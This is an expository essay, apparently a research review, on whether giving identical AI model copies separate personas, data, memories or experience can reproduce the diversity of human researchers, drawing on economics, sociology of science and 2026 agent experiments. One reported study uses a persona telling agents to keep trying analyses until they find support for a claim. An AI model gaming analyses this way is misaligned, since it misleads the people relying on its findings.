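Einiö, Feng and Jaravel (2025), in *Social push and the direction of innovation*, found a similar pattern for ordinary products. Innovators in the United States and Finland tend to make things bought by people of their own gender, age and socioeconomic status, a tendency called innovator–consumer homophily.

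Finding this required linking records of who makes products to records of who buys them. An earlier draft, *Social Push and the Direction of Innovation* (2023), describes the sources. Data on phone app use came from a panel of 10,000 Americans, and tens of thousands of households recorded the barcodes of what they bought. Databases of startups and patents covered founders and inventors, and Finnish administrative records added their parents' income.

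Homophily exists within narrow product categories as well as across industries, so it doesn't arise only because men and women go into different lines of business. It has also been stable in recent decades, although more women have become inventors. Purchases are a better guide than patents to who benefits, because many patents never become products. But the pattern has several possible explanations. A woman whose firm sells to women may be following her own tastes or what she knows from friends, or she may have found that investors would back her only if she made products for women.

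### Classmates by chance

Copies of one model have no inborn differences, so giving them different experiences could reproduce the pattern in innovators' choices only if those choices depend at least partly on experience.

*Social Exposure, Innovator-Consumer Homophily, and Inequality* (Einiö, Feng and Jaravel, 2025) uses data on Finnish college students to separate the influence of classmates from that of inborn preferences. Students can choose a course, but they have little control over who else enrols that year. In an invented example, a business course has 34 women among its 100 students one year and 46 the next. The men in both years chose the same course, so their inborn preferences should be about the same on average. If the men in the second year later start more firms that sell to women, the likely reason is that they had more female classmates. The comparison would be misleading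 if the course had changed and attracted a different kind of student.

Entrepreneurs who had studied with more women did more business aimed at female consumers. Those who had studied with more people from lower-income families were more likely to start a firm in a necessities industry, such as food. Having these classmates did not change how much the entrepreneurs earned, so they probably did not choose these markets just because they had heard they were more profitable. The effects were largest for men and for people from high-income families, two groups already over-represented among innovators.

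Einiö and colleagues use a model of the whole economy to estimate that differences in college peers explain around a quarter of homophily by gender. The rest could also come from experience, since college lasts only a few years and people learn from their families, friends and jobs, and from living in their own bodies.

### Professors who changed their topics

Scientists can also change research topics because of the people around them. Between 1960 and 1990, 76 American universities that had taught only men, among them Yale and Princeton, began to admit women, in different years. In *Undergraduate Gender Diversity and the Direction of Scientific Research*, Truffa and Wong (2024) compared universities that had made the change with those that had not yet done so. For example, if papers on gender increased by 10% at universities that still taught only men and by 50% at one that had begun to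 admit women, the estimated effect of admitting women would be 40 percentage points. This comparison removes most of the effect of the women's movement, which was influencing research everywhere in those years. The timing of the change also had little to do with what professors wanted to study, since administrators were mainly worried about money as applications fell.

Three to six years after the switch, the universities were publishing 44% more papers on gender. Most of the increase came from studies of women or of differences between the sexes. Changes in the share of researchers who were women explained only 6% of the increase. Researchers who had been there before the switch, most of them men, published 57% more such papers a year than they otherwise would have. The absolute numbers are small. On average, 79 more female students led to one more paper on gender a year.

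Truffa and Wong also looked for the reasons, and found that the universities began to offer more courses on gender and that researchers wrote more papers with female colleagues. In psychology, where undergraduates often serve as subjects, the increase was concentrated in experimental work. Once women enrolled, a psychologist whose volunteers had all been men had the data to compare men with women, and could do so without any change in values or way of thinking.

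In Pakistan, women could hold at most 20% of medical school places until a court struck the limit down in 1992, and their share more than doubled within a decade. In *With women in medicine, medical research starts asking different questions*, Aqeel describes a study she and two colleagues did of about 17,000 papers by authors in Pakistan. They compared specialties and districts where the share of female doctors rose a lot with those where it rose less. Each extra percentage point in women's share of doctors came with about 3% more research relevant to women and about 9% more research only about women. About a quarter of the increase in research relevant to women came just from including women in trials or surveys.

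Men who had published before the reform moved in the same direction as women. The places with the largest increases had started with the smallest shares of women, so some might have caught up without the reform. Aqeel reports evidence that research in these places had followed similar trends before the reform.

These results seem to conflict with Koning and colleagues' finding that women in supporting roles made no difference, because undergraduates have even less power than junior inventors. The reason may be that professors can change topic when something interests them, while the head of an invention team may have a product to finish. If so, an AI copy's unusual experience would influence other agents only if those agents were free to choose what to work on.

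### How much of this an operator could supply

If the people someone meets can change what they work on, part of a life history acts like information, which an operator could in principle supply. One copy could read patients' complaints to a hospital, and another could receive data from volunteers whom earlier studies had left out. The pattern in Finland fits this idea, since men and people from richer families probably had the most to learn from those classmates.

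However, the Finnish men could have read about women's needs before they went to college. Perhaps their classmates brought the subject up often enough that the men thought of it when they later looked for a business idea. A language model's training data also includes many accounts of what women want from products and doctors. To imitate the effect of classmates, an operator might have to give each copy a different set of these accounts and keep them in its context while it chooses a project. The Finnish study can't show whether that would be enough. The men may have changed direction because they cared about their friends, or because a classmate became their business partner or first customer.

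Mixing with others can also make people more alike. A man who studied with many women considers a wider range of products than he otherwise would, but his products differ less from theirs. When copies of an AI model pool their notes, their work also becomes more similar.

Knowledge that people gain from their own bodies may be harder to replace. Einiö and colleagues mention Louis Braille, who had been blind since the age of three and invented the reading system named after him. Charles Barbier, who could see, had already devised a code of raised dots. Barbier's symbols were up to six dots high, too tall for a fingertip to feel at once, and Braille reduced them to three. Braille discovered the problem by reading, though a blind reader could have explained it to Barbier. Copies of an AI model could get this kind of knowledge from people who try out the copies' designs, if somebody asks those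 people early enough.

Most of these studies measure what people work on, because a program can identify a topic from an abstract or a product from its barcode. They are much weaker evidence about whether people with different lives would answer the same question differently. The traits that Breznau and colleagues measured did little to predict the 73 teams' answers.

### Training in a different field

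Disciplinary training can affect the answers scientists find as well as the questions they ask, since it gives them different methods to try. In *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2010), Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani studied 166 scientific problems that companies had posted on InnoCentive, a website that offers prizes for solutions. More than 12,000 scientists took part, and the companies judged the entries without knowing who had sent them. Solvers were more likely to win when the problem was further from their own field.

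Women also did better than men. Jeppesen and Lakhani attribute this to women's position outside the inner circle of science, which may have given them different ways of looking at problems. Alternatively, women who had stayed in science despite the obstacles may have been more able on average.

In an earlier paper, Lakhani, Jeppesen and two colleagues reported that solvers had found answers to about 30% of the same 166 problems, which the companies' own laboratories had failed to solve. Most of the winners who replied to a survey had adapted an existing solution, either their own or someone else's.

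It doesn't follow that a typical physicist would do better than a typical chemist on a chemistry problem. The companies' specialists had already tried, so the remaining problems were ones the usual methods had failed to solve. The outsiders had also selected themselves, since a physicist who had no idea how to solve a chemistry problem would usually not send in an entry.

InnoCentive worked by showing each problem to thousands of people with different knowledge, in the hope that one of them had seen something like it before. Showing a problem to thousands of copies of one language model would gain much less, because the copies all have the same knowledge. Even a single copy, though, could suggest a method from acoustics for a problem in food chemistry, because the model has read about every field.

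An operator could easily tell each copy to approach the problem as a specialist in a different field. Since most winners had adapted an existing solution, this might work well for problems of this kind. It would fail when the winning method was a trick somebody had used in their own laboratory and never published. A copy might also imitate a specialist's opinions without any change in which methods it generates first.

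### What a mentor passes on besides a topic

Textbooks and papers contain much of what a discipline teaches, but an apprentice also spends years working with one person. Harriet Zuckerman interviewed American Nobel laureates for her book *Scientific Elite* (1977). Of the 92 who had done their prizewinning research in the United States by 1972, 48 had worked under an older laureate as students or junior colleagues. Many told her that they valued the standards they had picked up and a better sense of which problems were worth solving, and that the facts they had learned were the least important part. But gifted students and eminent scientists look for each other, so one can't tell how much of the students' success came from the teaching.

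Yifang Ma, Satyam Mukherjee and Brian Uzzi tried to reduce this problem in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (2020). They used records of who had trained whom for nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. Among mentors with similar records and reputations, they compared the students of those who later won a major prize with the students of those who did not. The prizewinners' students had trained before the prize was awarded, so they had not chosen a mentor who was already famous for it.

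These students were two to four times as likely as matched students to win a prize themselves, enter the US National Academy of Sciences or become one of the leading scientists in their field. They were also more likely to pioneer their own research topic. Students did best when they worked on original topics and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with the mentor. They had therefore gained more than knowledge of the mentor's subject. Ma and colleagues think the gain was largely tacit knowledge of how to produce and communicate important research.

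The matching doesn't rule out other explanations. The more promising students may sense which of two equally well-known scientists is more original and choose that person as a mentor. Mentors can also nominate former students for prizes and recommend them for jobs.

The findings still suggest that a copy could not acquire a mentor's influence by reading the mentor's papers, since those are available to everyone, not only the mentor's students. If the influence comes from daily judgements, better material would be comments on drafts, recordings of meetings and lists of projects the mentor considered and dropped. An operator could give one copy a cautious mentor's records and another copy a bold mentor's. If the influence comes from recommendations and introductions, these records would help very little.

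The best students' independence also matters for variety, because students who move to new topics add new research directions instead of more workers on their mentor's project. An AI copy given a memory file full of a mentor's conclusions might simply continue the mentor's project. An operator who wants copies to pursue new topics might do better to pass on the mentor's objections and leave out the mentor's favourite answers.

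### How narrow human science already is

Human scientists draw on only part of the variety in human lives. For *Socioeconomic roots of academic faculty* (2022), Allison Morgan and colleagues surveyed 7,204 professors in eight disciplines at American universities. About 22% had a parent with a PhD, compared with less than 1% of the general population. The proportion was even higher at prestigious universities and had hardly changed in 50 years.

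Alex Bell and colleagues (2019), cited on the project page *inclusive innovation*, found that American children with parents in the top 1% of earners were ten times as likely to become inventors as those with parents in the bottom half.

Hunter Wapman and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention*, examined records of nearly 300,000 faculty members at American universities that award doctorates. About a fifth of the universities had trained 80% of those with American doctorates. Berkeley, Harvard, Michigan, Wisconsin–Madison and Stanford alone had trained about one in eight. Few professors worked at a university more prestigious than the one where they had trained, so habits learned in training mostly spread from more prestigious universities to less prestigious ones.

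Where scientists train affects which ideas spread. In an earlier study, Morgan and others (2018) followed five research topics through computer science departments in the United States and Canada. They found that departments sometimes took up a topic by hiring someone who already worked on it. In their simulations, ideas from prestigious departments spread faster and further than equally good ideas from elsewhere.

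Scientists who trained at the same university still differ from one another. Two chemists from Berkeley had different childhoods and may have had different supervisors. Even five universities contain hundreds of research groups.

AI copies might still have one advantage over professors, because their training text includes accounts by patients, farm workers and prisoners, many of whom never had much chance of becoming scientists. But the text also includes much of what professors have published, and a model that learned what counts as a scientific question from those papers may overlook the same problems that professors do.

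## Direct comparisons of human researchers and AI systems on the same task

Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, gave 73 researchers and 25 language models the same task and compared how widely each group's answers varied. A language model's answers might vary as widely as the researchers' because it is trained on work that professors in many fields have published.

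### Predicting which papers discuss inequality

The 73 people were 13 professors and 60 doctoral students. They and the models predicted which of 13 features distinguish academic papers that discuss racial inequality from papers that don't, and did the same for gender inequality. The features included the paper's field, the number of authors, the estimated shares of female and of Asian authors, and how often the news had mentioned inequality in the previous three years.

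Each contributor picked the five features they expected to matter most and said whether each made such a paper more or less likely. They also picked three of the 78 possible pairs of features. A pair matters when one feature changes the effect of the other, for example, if having more female authors made the topic more likely in social science but not in engineering. Contributors explained their choices in writing and drew diagrams of causes and effects. They then saw the real patterns and could revise their explanations.

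Li and colleagues ran statistical programs on tens of thousands of papers to find the real patterns, and kept the five strongest features and the three strongest pairs. A contributor's score was the number of these they picked with the right direction, minus the number they picked with the wrong direction, divided by five for features and by three for pairs. A perfect forecast scores 1, and random guessing averages 0. The pooled scores below come from averaging a group's picks into one forecast.

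| Task | Average person | Average model | People pooled | Models pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
| Gender, single features | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
| Race, pairs | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |
| Gender, pairs | −0.005 | −0.013 | −0.009 | −0.017 |

The average model beat the average person by a wide margin on race pairs and narrowly on single features for gender. They tied on single features for race and also on gender pairs, where neither group did better than guessing. When pooled, people beat the models on single features for race, and the other pooled differences were not statistically significant.

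That one win is modest evidence. If the two groups were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time on one task, and roughly 9% of the time on at least one of four. Li and colleagues also did not include pooled forecasts in the plan they registered before collecting data. However, people kept their lead on single features when the groups were the same size, from two members up to 25, so the larger number of people does not fully explain that lead.

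The evidence that people differed more from one another is much stronger. Their forecasts were on average 86% more diverse than the models'. This figure combines two measures, how much the forecasts differed and how much their errors differed, and people were clearly more diverse on both in all four tasks.

### How disagreement raised the pooled score

The scoring rule makes it possible to calculate exactly how much pooling gains. Let a be a group's average individual score, n its size, and s the average similarity between two members' forecasts, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if their agreements and disagreements cancel out or they have no picks in common. It follows from the definitions that

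pooled score = a × √m, where m = n / (1 + (n − 1)s)

The formula for m is the same as the one for correlated errors, with the similarity of forecasts, s, in place of the correlation of errors. For single features on race, s was 0.49 among the people and 0.76 among the models, so m is about 2.0 for the 73 people and 1.3 for the 25 models. Individual people and models were about equally accurate, so this difference in m accounts for nearly all of the gap between the pooled scores.

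Adding a thousand more models as similar to each other as these would raise the pooled score only from 0.475 to 0.478. Copies of one model would probably be more alike. With a hypothetical similarity of 0.9, their pooled score could not exceed 0.44, however many copies were added.

Variety multiplies a group's existing accuracy, so it doesn't help a group that has none. On gender pairs, people disagreed widely, but their average score was about zero, and pooling their forecasts didn't raise it. On race pairs, the similarity between people's forecasts was only 0.12, so many were probably guesses. Pooling forecasts from an unlimited number of such people would give a score of only about 0.37, well below the models' 0.528. A group of similar forecasters can therefore do better than a varied group if its members are much more accurate.

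People and models also overlooked some of the same things. The share of female authors was among the strongest signs that a paper discussed racial inequality, but only 18 of the 98 contributors picked it. Only six picked the share of Asian authors for gender inequality, though it was among the strongest signs there too. Most contributors seem to have assumed that race-related features matter for papers on race and gender-related features for papers on gender. Pooling corrects an error like this only if enough members of the group don't make it.

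### What could explain the wider human spread

The written explanations differed even more than the forecasts. Li and colleagues used a language model to convert each explanation into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. By this measure, people's explanations were on average about 2.2 times as far from one another as the models'. A clustering program put between 92% and 100% of the models' explanations into a single cluster, depending on the task. It put at most 32% of the people's explanations into a cluster, and the rest had no close neighbours.

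Some of this distance may reflect style. The models' explanations were two to three times as long as the people's, and models tend to write similar, polished prose, whereas one professor may write in fragments and another in paragraphs. The forecasts are better evidence that people also differed in what they thought, because everyone picked from the same list.

People might also differ because some of them were careless. Li and colleagues removed two people who had rushed, and the others spent an average of 2.7 hours on the survey. Careless or random picks could still explain much of the variety on race pairs. They are a poor explanation for single features on race. Random picks would have lowered people's accuracy there, but people were as accurate as the models while disagreeing with one another about twice as much.

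On single features for race, the average model scored about the same as the average person and far below people's pooled judgements. Li and colleagues suggest that a second model adds little to the first because each has already combined a vast and largely shared body of knowledge. If that made one model equivalent to a crowd of experts, it should have scored like a crowd. The models share much of what they know, but they do not seem to have gained from it what a crowd gains by pooling its members' judgements.

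The comparison used 25 versions of models from seven developers rather than copies of one model. Nine were versions of ChatGPT, and several entries were the same model set to think for different lengths of time. Each version answered once, so the results can't show how much one model's answers vary from run to run. None of the models had a persona, a persistent memory or data of its own. The results therefore show how alike models are when nobody tries to make them different, whereas the people already differed from one another.

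Those differences don't seem to require a long career, since the doctoral students' explanations varied about as much as the professors'. This is a weak test because there were only 13 professors, and ten of them worked in psychology or organisational behaviour, whereas the students came from fields as different as mathematics, marketing and the life sciences. Long careers may have made the professors' explanations more varied, but their shared field may have offset this. The simpler reading is that whatever makes researchers differ on a task like this is mostly present by the time they are doctoral students, and could come from their earlier training or their lives outside science.

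### How people and models changed their minds

After seeing the real patterns, people rewrote their explanations more if their forecasts had been poor. On average, the models rewrote theirs 42% more than people did, but how much they rewrote was almost unrelated to how wrong their forecasts had been. Li and colleagues suspect that the models wrote a fresh answer to a longer prompt instead of correcting the old one.

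The evidence brought people's explanations about 12% closer together, but most remained outside any cluster. The models' explanations changed more and ended up in a single cluster on every task. If copies with different starting theories responded to evidence this way, they might lose their differences at the first shared result. A person whose theory has worked so far has a reason to keep it, and so continues to differ from colleagues with other theories.

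Reviewers could reduce the variety further. Two professors rated samples of the theories without knowing which came from models, and a language model rated all of them. All three preferred the models' theories. The language model gave higher ratings to theories with more causal paths and more words, but these theories did not predict the data any better. A research manager who selected theories by such ratings would mostly keep those from the models' cluster and discard the unusual human ones, without improving the forecasts.

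### Giving agents a belief

An operator can try to create variety by telling copies what to believe. Miao and colleagues tested this on copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, using the data on immigration and support for social policies that 73 human teams had analysed. Half the copies read a short paragraph saying that they believed immigration weakens support for welfare, and half read the opposite. All had the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and nobody told them to reach a particular result.

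With 20 agents for each belief, the average gap between the two groups' estimated effects was 0.020, about 72% of the 0.028 gap between the opposing human teams.

The records of the agents' work show how one paragraph had this effect. Each agent tried ten analyses in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the hundred to report. The two groups' results were nearly identical after the first round. They moved apart as the agents decided what to try next, and further apart when the agents chose what to report. For example, two agents with opposite beliefs both found that immigration went with slightly lower support for welfare. The agent that expected this took it as a finding. The other suspected that countries with more immigrants differed in other ways, and adjusted the analysis for those differences.

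Miao and colleagues also found a gap when they shuffled the data so that immigration could have no real effect on attitudes. This gap was smaller, at 0.008, but it came entirely from the agents' choices. Assigned beliefs can therefore make copies disagree even when the data contain no real effect.

The agents were also less like the human teams than the 72% suggests. In Z statistics, the gap between the two groups of agents was nearly nine times as large as the human gap. The agents' estimates differed about as much as the humans' did, but the agents reported them with much more apparent certainty. A similar average gap between groups is also little evidence of a similar spread within each group, which was most of the human variation.

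Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, varied both the persona and the model. In nearly 5,000 runs, agents built on four models tested three claims: that football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, that AI help makes programmers slower, and that people who watch more television news have political views that fit together more closely. The most sceptical of the five personas described the claim as implausible, while the most biased encouraged the agent to keep trying analyses until it found support.

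The share of agents that supported the claim rose by 34 to 66 percentage points between these two personas, depending on the dataset. The choice of model also shifted the results. But describing the claim as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, which seems to conflict with what Miao and colleagues found.

The amount of searching may explain this. The beliefs that Miao and colleagues assigned had almost no effect in the first round and gained influence over the next nine. Bertran and colleagues did not require their agents to complete ten rounds, so a belief may have had fewer chances to affect a choice. They also told agents exactly which quantity to estimate, but that is probably not the reason, because Miao and colleagues still found similar gaps when they fixed the quantity in advance. Nobody has yet varied the number of rounds while keeping the model and the data the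 same.

Some of the variety from personas came from bad practice. An AI auditor rejected more than half of the runs by the two personas that told agents to look for support, compared with just over a fifth of the other runs. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the differences between personas but did not remove them. An operator who wants a range of views from copies therefore has to check that the copies don't differ only in how closely they follow good practice.

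### Running the same model again

Copies also differ when nobody gives them a belief. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) had six models analyse records of government appointments in a Canadian province. They ran each of 48 combinations of model, prompt style and temperature ten times. Temperature controls how much chance affects each word. Runs with identical settings could give different estimates, even at a temperature of zero, where a model should always choose the most likely word.

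The estimates fell into distinct groups instead of spreading evenly. Cui and Alexander attribute this to small decisions about preparing the data, such as how to sort the records, how to handle missing values and which records to keep. Runs with the same decisions produced the same answer. Most runs showed no clear trend, but a few produced effects that a reader could have taken for real.

Repeated runs of a model did not protect against mistakes that the runs had in common. When Cui and Alexander split the task into separate prompts, all 40 runs of Gemini Flash 3 failed at the second step because they handled file locations incorrectly. When the models' estimates of how often officials were reappointed differed from a human analyst's, they were nearly always lower. The analyst was not necessarily right, but averaging does not cancel errors that run in the same direction.

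A larger collection of repeated analyses suggests that one model can still approach the same question in many different ways. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) examined 204 analyses of the red-card question by a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 19 by human teams. Bertran and colleagues had collected the model's analyses, using all five personas. Balaji and colleagues had language models extract the decisions from the code and group the ones that answered the same question, whereas researchers usually write a list of possible decisions and check which of them each analyst made.

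This produced 317 decision points, most of which came up in only a few analyses. Only 17 came up in at least a quarter of the analyses and also divided them. In an earlier attempt to sort the same agents' decisions into a fixed list, about a third did not fit anywhere, so one model had made many choices that nobody had thought to ask about.

The count of 317 decision points is uncertain. When Balaji and colleagues repeated the final grouping on identical input, they got from about 281 to 317, and the rare decision points were the least stable. Their method also keeps two decisions separate when it is unclear whether they are the same, which inflates the count. Adding the human analyses changed the map no more than repeating the grouping could, but 19 human analyses alongside 204 by agents are too few to show whether people make choices that the model never makes.

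### Differences that someone has named

Distinguishing between named and unnamed differences among researchers can reconcile these results. A named difference is one that somebody has identified well enough to put into an instruction, such as a belief that immigration weakens support for welfare, while an unnamed one affects a researcher's work without anyone having described it. A persona can reproduce much of a named difference, as it did for the agents with beliefs about immigration. On this view, the long tail of human explanations missing from the 25 models comes mostly from unnamed differences.

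This is an interpretation, since none of these researchers compared personas with human variety on the same open-ended task. Li and colleagues gave their models no personas, so the tail may have been missing only because nobody asked for it. Even a simple request for an unusual theory might have produced part of it.

The human teams' immigration results offer some evidence that the teams varied more in their approaches than the AI agents did. Miao and colleagues collected thousands of analyses from agents with favourable, unfavourable and neutral views, and about 20% of the human analyses used methods that appeared in none of them. Also, 13.5% of the human results were as extreme as the most extreme 5% of the agents' results. Miao and colleagues take this as a sign that human teams selected striking results to report. A wider range of approaches among the teams would also produce this excess,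 and the two explanations may both be true.

The many rare decisions that Balaji and colleagues found are evidence on the other side, because a single model produced them with only five short personas, and nobody had named them. They may be a different kind of variety, though. An agent that sorts its records in an odd way may not do so in its next session, and it doesn't go on to ask different questions, whereas a researcher may keep using an unusual theory for years. But the 73 people took the survey only once, so it is unknown how much of their variety would have lasted.

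Asking the same people to forecast again a few months later would help. If a person's new forecast resembled their own earlier one more than it resembled other people's, the difference would be lasting. Researchers could test copies of a model the same way, with and without a memory of the first session.

Researchers could test the interpretation by giving the four forecasting tasks to three groups of copies of one model. The first group would get no extra instructions. Each copy in the second would get a short description of one human participant's field, country and research topic. Each copy in the third would first work through a different set of papers and keep its own notes. If the interpretation is right, the descriptions will make the forecasts more varied but leave most of the explanations in one cluster. If the descriptions alone reduced the similarity of forecasts on race to the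 human level of 0.49 without lowering the average score, and also spread out the explanations, this kind of variety would not require separate histories.

It is unclear whether the long tail of unusual explanations is useful. An unusual theory isn't necessarily a good one, and someone who holds it may still make an ordinary forecast. Li and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could compare the pooled scores of people whose explanations fell in the cluster with those of equally large groups from outside it. If both did equally well, the unusual explanations would have contributed little to these forecasts, though one of them might still suggest an experiment that nobody else would have tried.

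## Experiments that give identical AI agents separate data and experience

Unlike a persona, which somebody has to think of first, separate experience might make copies of a model differ in ways nobody planned. Several experiments in 2026 tested this by giving agents with the same weights separate histories and letting them keep notes.

### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put thirteen agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island, each on its own identical copy. Each island had platforms of various heights, the tallest called the Spire, and loose objects: twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent received the position and shape of everything as text and had six commands, including jump, place and throw. Its instructions described it as curious and easily bored but gave it no task. Whenever it stopped, a program prompted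 it to carry on doing whatever it wanted.

After every hour, the program started a new session and reset the island. Each agent kept only its folder of files, which held a log of events, a document of techniques and beliefs, and any programs the agent had written. All thirteen agents began with the same weights, instructions and island, so at first they could differ only through randomness in the model's wording and small differences in timing. The notes allowed these differences to accumulate. For example, an agent that happened to climb something in its first hour could read about it at the start of the second and try to climb higher.

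After thirty hours the agents had quite different histories. Eight of the thirteen had reached the top of the Spire. Agent 12 never got onto a raised platform, and it was the only agent that had not written down that jumping while moving gets one onto a platform. It arranged the cubes into a picture on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions. At the start of a session it read the list of its earlier pictures and chose a subject that was missing, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat.

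About half of the agents learned that a block flies much higher if the thrower is in mid-jump. The researchers had not known this, because an AI coding tool had added the rule while writing the simulator. One agent guessed that a thrown object inherits part of the thrower's speed, predicted that a throw made while falling would not go as far, and confirmed the prediction.

### What the notes were worth

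An agent can write that it has learned something when it has not. To check for this, Cloos and colleagues tested the thirteen agents on four tasks they had not prepared for, with an hour for each, and tested thirteen new copies with empty memories on the same tasks. Experience clearly helped on three of the four tasks.

| Result | After 30 hours | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that built more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
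| Most five-block towers built by one agent | 16 | 6 |
| Average number of objects put on the Spire | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Agents that failed to throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 | More than half |

On the fourth task, building a single tall tower, the groups did about equally well. But two of the experienced agents managed only four blocks, fewer than any beginner.

To test whether the notes caused these results, the researchers chose three agents, erased every mention of one belief from each agent's files, and compared each edited agent with the original over five runs of each task. The twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, but Agent 2 knew that throwing the rock hard enough produces extra blocks. Without this knowledge, its average fell from six towers to two, while its results on the other three tasks did not change.

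Agent 7 had written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that throwing them was better. This was false, and when the researchers erased it, the agent built significantly taller towers. Agent 1 lost the mid-jump throw and took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the Spire. But it got more objects onto the Spire in the other task, probably because it went back to carrying them up and placing them.

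The deletions are the best evidence that separate experience gave copies different abilities. The main tests are weaker evidence because each agent took each test only once and the beginners varied too. Agent 7 resembles a laboratory with a bad habit, since it presumably had trouble placing blocks at some point, wrote down a general rule, and then had little reason to try again.

However, the thirteen agents' different abilities were easier to transfer than a laboratory's habits, because they were stored in text files that any copy could read. Agent 12 could probably have learned in seconds what it had missed for thirty hours. Western physicists, by contrast, still could not reproduce Moscow's sapphire measurements when they had the published method.

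Because the weights never changed, an agent could keep what it learned past the hourly reset only by recording it in its files. It could save a route up the Spire as ten numbered steps, or save a program that set up bowling pins. A skill that it could not put into words or code would be lost at the next reset, except for whatever a later session could work out from the examples in the log. Agents that learn only in this way can build up different explicit knowledge, but they will have little tacit knowledge of their own.

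### Thirteen histories made of the same material

Agents on different islands also took up the same familiar pastimes, such as building towers, laying out mandalas, shooting baskets through the ring and reproducing constellations. An agent that sets up ten cubes in a triangle and rolls a rock at them is bowling, which every copy read about in pretraining. Experience affected which of these ideas an agent took up and how far it pursued them, but there is less evidence that it gave any agent an idea the others would never have had.

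Cloos and colleagues measured variety in a way that could have hidden a new idea. They watched recordings, listed the activities that recurred, and had a language model sort each stretch of every agent's time into the list. Something new would have ended up under a heading such as "other experiment". A fairer search for novelty would look for activities that appear on only one island, then rerun that island many times to see whether they come up again.

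The agents may also share mistakes in reasoning. One agent concluded that the ring travelled further than other objects because its shape gave it an aerodynamic advantage, but the simulator has no air. The agent had compared measurements that were not comparable and used general knowledge to explain the difference. Separate islands do not protect against this kind of error, since any copy could use the same knowledge of real rings to explain the same misleading measurements.

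### Swapping memories among fifty agents

If notes make copies differ, giving one agent a second agent's notes should make it behave like the second. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated social network in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. All fifty agents ran on the same model, Qwen3.5-122B, but each had an assigned persona and wrote its own memory. They could post publicly, send private messages or join group discussions, and they had no task.

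To test the transplants, the researchers added a fifty-first agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They measured behaviour with 40 tasks and placed each agent on a scale, with 0 at the centre of the ordinary agents and 1 at the authoritarian agent's most extreme result. Ordinary agents averaged 0.19 and the authoritarian agent averaged 0.90. Twenty ordinary agents that kept their own personas but received the authoritarian agent's memory averaged 0.60. Agents with the authoritarian persona and the ordinary agents' memories averaged 0.57.

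A transplanted memory therefore moved the recipient well over half of the way toward the donor, which is a large effect for notes it had not written. The rest of the difference came mainly from the persona, which is also text, and none of it came from the weights, which were the same in every agent. An operator who copied the memory and the persona would have copied nearly everything that made the agent different.

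The researchers also swapped two agents' memories and conversation histories, then restarted the running network. By then, the authoritarian agent had stopped acting. An ordinary agent given its memory and history did nothing for 24 hours, but took 49 actions when the researchers restarted the network without the swap. On average, across four such transplants, the recipients' rate of choosing private messages over public posts moved 93% of the way towards the donor's, but their choice of contacts moved only about a third of the way.

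One reason is that an agent still received posts from the accounts it had followed before the exchange. Part of its individuality therefore lay in its position among the other agents, outside its files. Position is harder to copy than memory, because two agents with the same notes cannot both be the one a third agent usually writes to. But position can still pass from one agent to another. After one exchange, an agent's regular correspondent stopped writing to it and began writing to the agent that had received the first agent's memory.

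Scientists also differ partly because different people send them drafts and ask them for help, which affects what they work on. An operator could give each copy of a model different human colleagues. The copies would then keep receiving different material even if they pooled their notes every night.

These results are limited because all twenty memory transplants used the same extreme donor, and the tasks measured personality and behaviour, not research. The agents also had different personas from the start, so a memory partly reflected the persona of the agent that wrote it. However, agents may not need assigned personas to become different. Liu (2026) reports in *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* that Takata, Masumori and Ikegami found that initially identical agents came to differ in behaviour and personality by talking in groups.

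### What repeats when the same world runs again

Alisch and colleagues ran the fifty-agent network ten times from the same starting point, which shows how much of its history was due to chance. In every run the agents talked widely at first and then dropped most of their contacts. A few pairs kept talking, and the researchers counted a pair as lasting after seven straight hours of contact.

In an average run, about 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs lasted. Over the ten runs, 544 different pairs lasted at least once, 370 of them in only one run. But 23 pairs lasted in four or more runs, whereas about 12 would have done so if each agent had kept its usual number of partners and they had been picked by chance. Of the 37 measures the researchers took in each run, 32 were stable across runs, so the overall pattern was largely predictable even though most of the particular friendships arose by chance.

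Copies doing research might behave in the same way, with different agents making the discoveries in each run while the community as a whole covers similar ground. The individual histories would then overstate how much variety there was. We can't tell from a single run whether this happens, but the island's thirteen agents provide thirteen runs.

Changing the model could have a much larger effect than running the same one again. Agents on Qwen had an average of 3.2 lasting partners each, while agents with the same personas on Gemini 3.8 Flash had 39 out of a possible 49, though Gemini was run only once. A different model does not always produce a different society, since agents on Llama 4 Scout had 2.6. But no Qwen run came close to the Gemini result, so an operator who wants variety may get more of it by adding a second model than by giving copies of one model separate histories.

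### How long a difference lasts

The island agents kept their differences through thirty hourly resets, and agent 12 did not climb onto a platform in the later tests either. A small experiment in Tallam's *Layered Mutability* (2026) suggests that notes can even outlast the instruction under which an agent wrote them. Tallam first gave an agent a self-description that favoured caution, then replaced it with one that favoured quick, decisive answers. Under the second description, the agent dealt with users who rewarded speed and confidence, and saved what it learned from them. Tallam then restored the cautious description and left the notes in place.

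A second model scored the agent's answers for decisiveness. The agent scored 2.0 with the cautious description and 7.0 with the decisive one. It scored 5.4 after switching back to the cautious description, so about two-thirds of the change remained.

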